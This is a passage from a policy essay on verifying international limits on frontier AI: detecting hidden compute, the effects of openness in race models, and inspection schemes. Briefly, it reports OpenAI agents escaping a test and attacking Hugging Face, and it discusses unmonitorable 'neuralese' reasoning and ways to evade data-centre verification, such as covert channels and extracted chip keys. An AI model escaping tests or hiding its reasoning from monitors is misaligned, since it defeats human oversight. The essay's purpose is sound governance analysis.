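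A site with 10,000 H100s is near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, and it could train a model at California's threshold in under a year. The owner would need more chips for the failed runs and smaller experiments that come first. The model would also lag well behind the best ones if lawful developers had kept advancing. But if the strictest proposal has the right limit, a much smaller site would be a concern, since the table shows that 1,000 chips could reach that limit in a month.

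More efficient training would make AI projects even harder to detect. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, which is within the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited, then after three years a developer could match the results of a 10²⁶-calculation training run with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that in three and a half months, using cooling equipment that looks much like a supermarket's.

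A hidden project would still have to find or copy the better algorithms, though it could find some of them with very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop about half of the innovations in the two models. Nobody knows a reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations give different benefits at different scales. A hidden team without a large cluster could therefore have no good way to tell which of its promising ideas work.

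### Many small sites

A state could also divide a large project among many buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100 chips spread over 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres, though with excellent connections between them. If spreading the work out raised the cost by 30%, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

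According to the report, a state could probably hide each of these sites if it already had the chips. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that several methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. MIRI wants an international halt to frontier AI, so it has an interest in showing that one could work. The two views can be reconciled. Spreading a project across many sites makes it harder to see from above, but easier to discover through people who know about it. Twenty sites need more staff, deliveries and landlords than one, and a single informant might know about several of them.

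Informants are a smaller risk for a state with loyal security services and many existing military bases. Such a state may have the most trouble getting 100,000 chips, which is another reason to track chips from the factory.

### Stolen models and smaller dangers

The quickest way for a hidden project to catch up is to steal somebody else's model. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China's motives for theft are growing because the best models now give an advantage in hacking. Outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found, and these lists would be useful to an intelligence agency even without the model.

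A project that steals a model starts level with the developer it stole from and needs chips only to run or adapt the model. The strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would also ban further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ calculations. On the same assumptions as before, 100 H100s could do that much in about a month, and they would fit in a shipping container. After the theft, the slowdown calculated earlier would apply again, so the hidden project would fall behind unless it could steal the next model too. Distillation, which means training on another model's answers, could also help it keep up without stealing weights.

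Preventing a state from stealing model weights is expensive. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the highest security level proposed by the research organisation RAND, which requires developers to withstand spy agencies that have more than a thousand people and years to spend on one operation. In AI 2040, the lawful developers stay paused until they are confident that they can prevent such theft, and resume building stronger models in January 2030. If they are wrong, the weights could be stolen, and the calculations about hidden chips would lose much of their value.

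Some dangerous uses of AI do not require training a frontier model. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and running that many agents takes far less compute than training the model behind them. A specialised model for designing weapons may also be much smaller than a general-purpose one. No plausible search of buildings or electricity records would find a project this small.

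But these smaller projects add less to the objection than they seem to, because anyone can already download open-weight models that are only several months behind the best closed ones. A criminal or government satisfied with those abilities doesn't need to train a model in secret. A concealed training project creates a new danger only if it produces something its owner could not have downloaded, and that gets harder as developers release stronger open-weight models.

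## How openness affects a concealed rival and the race with it

A hidden project with few chips would do its own research slowly, so it could gain a lot by copying other people's. People who raise this possibility tend to treat three claims as one: that disclosure by open developers does not restrain a concealed rival, that it gives the rival useful knowledge, and that it makes the race between them more dangerous. Nobody disputes the first claim. Anthropic's safety reports, for example, do not restrain a secret military laboratory. How much the rival learns depends on what the developers disclose, and the effect on the race depends largely on how close the competitors are.

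### What a rival can use

An incident report is not much use to somebody who wants to build a stronger model. When OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, anyone running a hidden project who read the news learned that their own agents might do the same. If they acted on that warning, everyone else would benefit. A report could do harm by describing an unfixed software flaw, but the developer can leave that detail out for a few weeks and still explain what happened.

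Anyone with the chips can use a published training method, and a rival that reads about it can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Model weights are even more useful to a rival.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, draws similar distinctions. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. He saw both benefits and drawbacks in openness about capabilities, and worried most about openness in science and source code. The table applies his distinctions to a concealed rival and adds incidents and weights.

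| What a developer reveals | What outsiders gain | What a concealed rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Warning of failures they may face too | Little, if the report leaves out unfixed flaws |
| Safety techniques | A chance to check and improve them | Safer models, if it bothers to use them |
| Goals and governance | Grounds for trust or protest | Almost nothing |
| Capabilities | Time to prepare | Proof of what is possible, and a measure of how far behind it is |
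| Algorithms and code | Expert scrutiny of the research | Much of the research it would otherwise have to do |
| Weights | Independent testing | The finished model |

Like Alexander, Bostrom feared that publishing code would take away a careful leader's advantage. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data. Suppose a developer needs six months to install and test controls after the rest of a powerful AI is working. With a year's lead it can do this and still finish first, but with a month's lead it would have to let somebody less careful go first. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

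Published ideas also help small groups more than large ones. Bostrom illustrates this with a model, which he admits is too simple to be realistic, in which building an AI takes several separate discoveries. As an invented example, suppose there are five discoveries and a small team has a 10% chance of making each one within a few years. A group ten times as large has about a 65% chance of making each one. The large group then has about a 12% chance of making all five, while the small team has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If other people publish four of the discoveries, the small team needs only the last one, and its chance rises to 10%. A hidden team would still need enough chips to use what it had learned.

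The effect of openness also depends on when a developer publishes. Code released long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then even if the developer had tried to keep it secret. A developer could therefore publish its early work and stop later, but if it keeps that option, nobody can rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits of AI.

Bostrom also saw advantages in outside scrutiny. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because a model that cannot do a task visibly fails at it. Outside experts should therefore improve safety work more than capability work. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans. Existing disclosure laws are close to this. They let companies redact trade secrets, so a hidden project that read every filing would learn very little about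 how to train a better model.

He also argues that if a government can see exactly how capable a company's models are, it knows when to take the company over. Disclosing capabilities could therefore help create a secret state project.

### Four regimes for AI research

The AI Futures Project wants much more openness than any existing law requires. Its plan for a slowdown until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July, would also force AI companies to be more transparent. The group compares four research regimes within the plan's hypothetical deal between the United States and China, and guesses how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under three of them.

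| Regime | Who can follow frontier research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | What a covert project gets from a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% | 4.7-fold |
| Filtered transparency | Staff and auditors, with edited reports for others | 47% | 3-fold |
| Algorithmic security | Staff and auditors confined to the site | 14% | 1.4-fold |
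| Halt to large-scale research | Nobody, because there is none | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Under total research transparency, which the group prefers, the public could see nearly all algorithms, code and experiments as soon as the researchers did. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run tests on a half-trained model. The weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay inside, where even the company's own researchers could not view them directly. To make theft harder, the data centres would send out only about a megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything they sent. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, could still be sent out in about 12 days, so security would also depend on someone noticing weights disguised as other data.

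Filtered transparency would put the researchers and their computers inside a security boundary, together with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors would write reports on the work, and both governments would have to approve what left the site. But researchers could go home, and they would probably carry many of the algorithms out in their heads. Algorithmic security would close that route by forbidding researchers and auditors to leave or send messages out. The public would then have to trust the auditors almost completely. A halt would ban research that needs a lot of compute, so inspectors would only have to check what the chips were doing and would not need to see any algorithms.

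The group calls its percentages very rough and admits that its members are not security experts. Even total transparency would not leak everything, because some progress consists of huge datasets or software designed for particular hardware. The table's last column is calculated from the group's figures, assuming that they apply to progress measured in multiples. On that assumption, choosing total over filtered transparency would make a covert project about 1.6 times as efficient for every tenfold improvement by lawful developers. That gain equals less than a year of progress at recent rates. Choosing total transparency over algorithmic security would make the covert project about 3.4 times as efficient, which is similar to more than tripling its chips.

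### Why its authors would accept the leak

The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Under its plan, American and Chinese officials would repeatedly have to decide which lines of research were too dangerous. If the evidence is secret, the only experts who have seen it are employees of the companies the officials want to regulate. Officials could show it to rival companies, which would gladly point out a competitor's recklessness but might all oppose a rule that bound the whole industry. Publishing the evidence would let any competent person look for mistakes in a safety argument, and let a court or legislature check whether a regulator is being fair.

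The group's other main reason for favoring openness is the risk of abuse of power, including secret loyalties. It also expects openness to weaken the incentive to race. For example, a company might gain an advantage by letting its model reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that nobody can read, instead of in English. The company would then lose the ability to monitor its model, and if rivals could copy the method immediately, it would gain no lasting advantage.

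*Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR staff member, supports this from experience. METR had just spent months questioning AI companies for a public report on the risk of losing control of AI. It had to justify each question in advance by linking it to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. When more experts saw the material, they raised points the small group had missed.

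The article acknowledges that total transparency would practically wipe out the companies' valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. The writer expects the world to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. The AI Futures Project also expects leading companies and much of the American government to oppose its plan. It concedes that companies might avoid potentially embarrassing research, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they could not keep the results private.

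One proposed way to limit leaks is for governments to restrict algorithmic research, so that there are fewer new algorithms to leak. AI would then improve mainly through larger numbers of chips, which a covert project cannot copy. The AI Futures Project's scenario describes what happens when this goes wrong. Researchers get close to an AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice and argue in public about whether to allow it. The breakthrough would be worth a great deal of money, but it would undermine existing safety arguments and be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

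### What critics of total transparency say

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan argued for nearly the opposite policy. He feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres worthless. He wanted governments to treat advanced AI research like military radar, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they learned. He also wanted the United States and China to place officials in each other's laboratories.

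Another commenter pointed out that if both governments watched all the research, both would know about the efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. This kind of secrecy would keep dangerous knowledge from criminals and small companies, but it would do much less to restrain state programmes, which are the hardest to restrain by other means. Spies can also steal the secrets. Soviet espionage during the Second World War probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, according to research cited by Emery-Xu and two colleagues, whose model of technology races appears below. The first commenter replied that any delay was worth having, because he thought an extremely efficient algorithm would probably lead to human extinction whoever held it.

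Several people doubted that publishing algorithms would remove the incentive to discover them, because a company that has an idea first can profit from it before others catch up, and because researchers like to publish. According to one comment, one of the plan's authors accepted this on a podcast and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. If regulation failed and transparency continued, researchers would keep making discoveries and covert projects would receive about two-thirds of them.

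Regulation could easily fail without a dramatic breach. One critic imagined an Indian company publishing a paper too vague for anyone to reproduce. American officials take weeks to raise it with their Indian counterparts, and by then companies elsewhere have copied the method. Everyone lets it pass because nothing terrible has happened. The critic would restrict chips instead, because governments can count them. *Plan A* reports a related objection from Tom Davidson, who wrote about AI-enabled coups. The stock of chips that the plan builds up as its main defence against leaked algorithms would be "dry tinder", which companies could quickly turn to research if the deal collapsed.

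Critics also noted that openness is hard to reverse. A government that keeps an algorithm secret can still publish it later, but it cannot undo publication. This is a good reason to try filtered transparency first, and *Plan A* lists that approach as a variant that might win political approval more easily.

Séb Krier objected to the power that Plan A gives regulators, whom he described as a cadre of elites who decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that American and Chinese regulators would ban some research, but argues that everyone could see the evidence behind a ban. That answer works only under total transparency, because under algorithmic security the public would have to trust the regulators' account of the evidence.

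### How information can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how openness between competitors affects a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

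A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so when *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than skipping precautions, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning all of them.

Two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows any capability, even its own. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but it would also add a 10% risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

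If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. A team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If its rival has a capability of 1.0, the stronger team wins and has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead. The team with capability 1.2 is 0.2 ahead, so it cuts its safety to 0.2, the highest level at which the other team would not gain by overtaking it. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If the rival's capability were only 0.1, the leader could take every precaution and still win, so the chance of disaster would be zero.

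Knowing the rival's capability therefore helps when the gap is wide and hurts when it is narrow. In this example the harm is greater on average. The leader's average lead is half its capability, so the two rules would give the same average safety if safety had no upper limit. But a team cannot be more than completely safe, so the part of a lead above 1 adds no safety and cannot offset the danger of the close races.

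| What the teams know | Disaster risk when *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 | Disaster risk when *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The last column shows that the result can reverse when enmity is lower. A team that knows it is behind may then prefer to let its rival succeed, so the leader has less to fear and keeps more of its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, and withholding it when either is higher. Their model is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but a modern developer knows how many chips it has and how its last model performed.

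The model is often a poor guide to disclosure law because the only information it includes is about capability. Its teams do not learn about each other's accidents, and no regulator or customer punishes them for taking risks. The model gives a reason to be careful about publishing a precise ranking of frontier developers when they are nearly level, but no reason to hide a failed safety test or a break-in by an AI agent.

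### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and the probability that the first one wins is

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, and *m* is "decisiveness", or how reliably a better score brings victory. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

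The case for secrecy is weaker when luck plays a large part in who wins. If cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, even evenly matched rivals have little reason to do it. In the paper's plotted example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. According to the paper, decisiveness is likely to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. AI could fit either description. Developers can predict fairly well how more compute will improve a familiar kind of model, but they may still need an unpredictable discovery to build something far more capable.

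The paper illustrates both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate information would have shown the Americans that they had no need to hurry. In the space race, accurate information had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed everybody that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States sped up its own programme. South Africa's hidden bomb programme did not provoke a race because its rivals did not know how far it had got.

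These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not test the model on a full set of races. American leaders also had political reasons to respond to Sputnik that had little to do with how close the race was.

In a model described in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a rival that is far behind leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader, as long as it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. Between bitter enemies, however, a wider gap can increase the danger, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their summary of this work, because a desperate state may use a technology before anyone has learned how to make it safe. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous one. The leader would be trading openness for restraint, which it cannot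 do with a project it does not know about.

### A race with one visible side

In both race models, the two sides have the same access to information. But a concealed project could see an open developer's progress while hiding its own, which would give it an advantage. This imbalance could push the open developer towards recklessness. Fear of a hidden rival can drive a race even if the rival is far behind or does not exist. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

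A small change to the 2013 model gives some idea of the effect. Suppose a known developer publishes its capability and safety level, and a hidden rival sees both before choosing its own safety level. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 as before, the known developer does best by setting its safety at half its capability, just as it would if neither side could see the other. The rival then takes as many precautions as it can while still winning. The total risk of disaster is 33%, the same as when both sides keep their capabilities private, but the hidden rival wins 75% of the time instead of 50%.

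In this example, one-sided openness does not make a disaster more likely, but it changes who ends up with the AI. That helps explain why national security officials and AI safety researchers can disagree about the same policy. The result may reassure someone who mainly fears an accident, but it won't reassure someone who mainly fears that a hostile government will win the race.

### Whether restraining known developers is futile

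Now suppose that a law forces the known developer to take every precaution and cannot touch the hidden rival. The effect depends heavily on how the rival behaves. It might care about disasters and cut only the corners that it must cut to win, or it might take no precautions at all. With the same numbers as before, the model gives these results:

| Known developer | Hidden rival | Disaster risk | Hidden rival wins |
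|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own safety level | Cuts only the corners it must | 33% | 75% |
| Must be completely safe | Cuts only the corners it must | 17% | 88% |
| Chooses its own safety level | Takes no precautions | 83% | 75% |
| Must be completely safe | Takes no precautions | 88% | 88% |

If the rival fears disasters, the law halves the risk of one, even though the rival wins more often. The rival is under less pressure from a slower competitor, so it can be more careful too. If the rival is completely reckless, the law slightly raises the risk, because the side that is certain to cause a disaster wins more often. Supporters of the futility claim usually have this reckless rival in mind. But a secretive government can still care about an accident in its own country, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of recklessness.

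The table also assumes that the hidden rival is as capable as the known developer on average. This probably overstates the rival's capability, since estimates of hidden compute suggest that a covert project's own research would be many times slower. Suppose the known developer has a capability of 1.5 and the rival can have at most 0.5. If the developer wrongly fears that the rival is its equal, it sets its safety at 0.75 and runs a 25% risk of disaster. A law that required complete safety would remove that risk, and the developer would still win. The greater the developer's lead, the more safety a government can demand without changing the winner. Theft of weights and leaks of algorithms shrink that lead, so a country that wants strict rules for its own developers has a strong reason to prevent them.

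A hidden project could also cause a disaster without winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. If the winner counts for 70% and the loser for 30%, raising the winner's safety from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the risk of disaster by 28 percentage points, however careless the loser is. But each state voluntarily takes fewer precautions in this version, because its rival shares the benefit. Other dangerous projects are therefore a reason to regulate the known ones, since unregulated developers will take too few precautions.

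Disclosure could still be harmful if it made hidden projects much more dangerous. In the earlier example, where publicity cuts the open developers' chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 2%, the hidden projects' chance would have to rise from 10% to more than 17% to cancel the benefit. Publishing every new algorithm might raise it that much. Incident reports and safety tests seem unlikely to, because they contain little that would help anyone build a stronger model.

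## Inspection between states as a remedy for concealment

Strict rules for known developers do not apply to a rival government's secret laboratory. California's fines and China's filing rules, for example, do not reach foreign militaries. A government that gains from secrecy has no reason to follow another country's disclosure law, because it would give away information and get nothing in return. If two governments agreed to inspect each other, each would at least get evidence that the other was keeping to the same limits.

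### What a government gains by admitting inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this bargain mathematically. One state is tempted to arm in secret, and its rival offers concessions if it does not. An arms race or a war would cost both of them, so a deal saves an amount *S* that the rival can use as a reward. Let *G* be what the cheat gains if it gets the new weapon, *k* the cost of trying, *q* the chance that it succeeds in a given period, and *d* the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the deal can hold if

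[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)] × *S* ≥ *qG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward that a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. With invented values of 20 for *S*, 100 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the rival must detect at least 39% of attempts if a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period. If that chance is 20%, the rival must detect at least 94%. The chance of success could rise as AI models do more of the work of building their successors, so inspections that are good enough now might not be later.

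The model also assumes that everyone notices when a state has acquired the new weapon. A covert AI project could succeed unnoticed, and its owner would still keep the reward by using its AI for hacking or planning. That would make the inspectors' task somewhat harder than the formula suggests.

The United States and China would not gain equally from a deal. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that the AI Futures Project expects China to find a deal attractive because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would be giving up a lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. To accept a deal, an American president would therefore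 have to fear the technology itself or doubt that the lead would last.

### Checking a declared data centre

A declared data centre can also do undeclared work, so inspectors need to do more than find hidden buildings. For example, if two governments agreed to limit the training of new models, one could declare a site with 100,000 H100s and still use it for training beyond the limit.

Inspectors would start with the chips, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The owner would give them a list of its chips, and they would count the chips and compare the list with the manufacturers' sales records. Other inspectors at the factories would add new chips to the register as they left the production line.

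The inspectors then have to make sure the chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors could do this immediately with repeat visits and security cameras. Later, chips might prove their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could have another machine answer instead.

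A chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, published at Oxford, 2026) proposes a device that records everything entering or leaving a data centre. For each batch, the device calculates a hash, a short string of numbers that works like a fingerprint. The inspectors receive only the hashes, from which they cannot reconstruct the data, and the owner has to keep the originals. Months later, the inspectors can pick a hash and demand the data behind it. A secure facility then checks the data without showing them to the inspectors. If the owner has altered even one character, the hash will not match.

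An owner might smuggle out results by hiding them in the traffic, for example in the gaps between packets of data or in technical fields that normally hold random numbers. The device therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and fills those fields with new random numbers. Both governments contribute to the numbers, and each must commit to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can use them to send a message. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables so each side can check what the other's equipment is sending, and neither has to trust a processor that the other may have tampered with.

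The biggest remaining leak is through the AI's own answers. Chips produce tiny rounding differences, so anyone who repeats a calculation has to tolerate small deviations, and the owner could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could also carry data, but at only about 1,000 bits a day, the same model would take some 22 million years. Software that makes calculations exactly repeatable would close most of the larger leak, and DeepSeek has already released some.

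Even a perfect recorder would not stop secret work inside the building. To catch that work, inspectors would require the owner to declare every job the chips run. They would rerun a sample of those jobs on computers that both governments trust, and use power meters to estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the chips did more work than the declared jobs needed, the excess might be cheating.

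If the limit on training is strict, inspectors must account for nearly all of the chips' time. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s supply 72 million hours of chip time. If inspectors can account for 97% of it, the other 3% is enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, assuming as before that the chips achieve 40% of their maximum rate. That is small compared with a limit of 10²⁶, but it is three times a limit of 10²⁴. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time every month.

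A cruder method avoids examining the jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer customers' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

### What exists and what engineers still have to build

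*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sorts these methods and others into six "layers". Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a state trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would expose cheating | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips log their own work | Some features are already common | Protection against a state that owns the chips or doubts their maker |
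| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | Designs and many of the components | A tested device, and a way to match the data to declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show more work than the owner declared | The basic instruments | Reliable analysis, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers for reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
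| Interviews with staff | Answers contradict each other | Precedents in other fields | A dependable way to spot a practised liar |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Agencies that already do this | A way to convince third parties without exposing sources |

The last three of the six layers are the closest to ready, but they are less independent than they appear, because a security service that vets a project's staff, coaches them for interviews and watches whom they meet would weaken all three. The layers that rely on equipment would not have this weakness, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

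Estimates of how long that will take are fairly short. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and Alexander gives one to two years for the equipment in Plan A. Both estimates come from people who want the work to happen. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of their recorder in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. This gap is less worrying than it looks, because other engineers have built similar traffic-cleaning hardware that works at full speed, but nobody has yet tested the whole design.

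Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so governments could pay for one long before they agreed on a treaty. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, wants a team of professional attackers to control the tests and publish the results, including failures. That seems essential, because a government will not rely for its security on equipment that only its inventors have tried to fool.

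### The secrets an inspector might learn

Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors might learn, rather than the difficulty of seeing cheating. A state can always prove its innocence by letting inspectors go anywhere, but they may then learn things that would help their own government win a war. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. Sometimes no level of openness satisfies both conditions.

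Iraq had suspended its secret weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors because it believed that the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction helped convince American leaders that Saddam still had weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

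According to Coe and Vaynman, inspection is least risky where civilian firms own the site and few other secrets are nearby. Most AI data centres belong to civilian firms, but they hold extremely valuable model weights. An inspector who copies the weights has the model itself, whereas one who tours a uranium plant may learn how to build a better plant.

Engineers have tried to design equipment that gives inspectors the information they need without exposing the weights. Cankaya and colleagues' recorder gives them only hashes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a sealed computer that checks the underlying data and reports its findings in a format that both governments have agreed in advance. In the simplest case, it might report only whether a training run stayed below the limit. If the equipment works, it should address the concern about weights well,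 though the sealed computer would be an obvious target for spies.

The recorder can also conflict with a developer's own security. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that a workshop found possible conflicts with the encryption requirements of the highest security level, which is meant to withstand foreign spy agencies. One workaround is to record the encrypted traffic and have the owner keep the keys, so that the secure facility can decrypt a sample later.

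Military work is harder to protect because inspectors could learn something without reading any of it. If traffic to an army's AI system doubled overnight, a foreign government might guess that an operation was about to begin. Sending the hashes a few weeks late would hide this, but it would also give a cheating state a few more weeks. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a related dilemma in which governments want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits. The same AI chips can serve both.

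An army would probably ask to keep some of its chips away from inspectors. Whether the other side could agree depends on how much computation the treaty allows for training a model. If the limit is 10²⁶ calculations, 1,000 H100s in a closed room would need about eight years to reach it, so inspectors could count the chips going in and otherwise leave the room alone. If the limit is 10²⁴, the same chips could reach it in a month. A very strict treaty therefore leaves little space for military secrets, which makes it harder to accept for the governments that most need to sign it.

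### Plan A and the MIRI treaty

Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty both start with an agreement between the United States and China and would put nearly all AI chips under inspection. They differ on how the chips may be used.

| | Plan A | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Slow AI development and delay superintelligence until about 2040 | Halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades |
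| Training | Allowed in audited data centres, below a ceiling that both countries raise together | Banned above 10²⁴ calculations; needs approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Chips outside monitored sites | As few as possible | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together |
| Inspection | American and Chinese auditors and monitoring equipment at each other's sites | Continuous physical access at first, with tamper-resistant chip features later |
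| Other countries | Observers with a share of the benefits | Members of the treaty, under pressure to join |

Under Plan A, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training models while auditors from the other country watched. In the mid-2030s, the companies would pause when their models roughly matched the best human experts, and use those models to work on safety. The auditors would have to judge whether each new model was below that level, which is difficult because developers can't yet reliably measure a model's abilities.

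Inspectors under the MIRI treaty would have a simpler job at large sites, where they would mostly need to determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. But they would also have to police very small sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take some five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, the treaty's limit for training. Sixty such clusters could do it in a month if they worked together without any loss of speed, and each would be small enough to be legal. The limit would also rule out training some models that people can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

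The MIRI treaty can tolerate fewer missing chips than Plan A, because a hidden project would keep advancing while lawful research is halted. The treaty's advantage is that nobody has to decide which frontier models are safe enough to build. The choice between the two depends largely on whether inspectors would be better at finding small clusters or at judging the safety of powerful models, and they have had little practice at either.

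Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would end the American lead, hurt the industry and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. It would also ban some AI research and allow members to disrupt a dangerous project by force if sanctions failed. They admit that the political will for it does not exist.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China first held official talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. No official dialogue followed for two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

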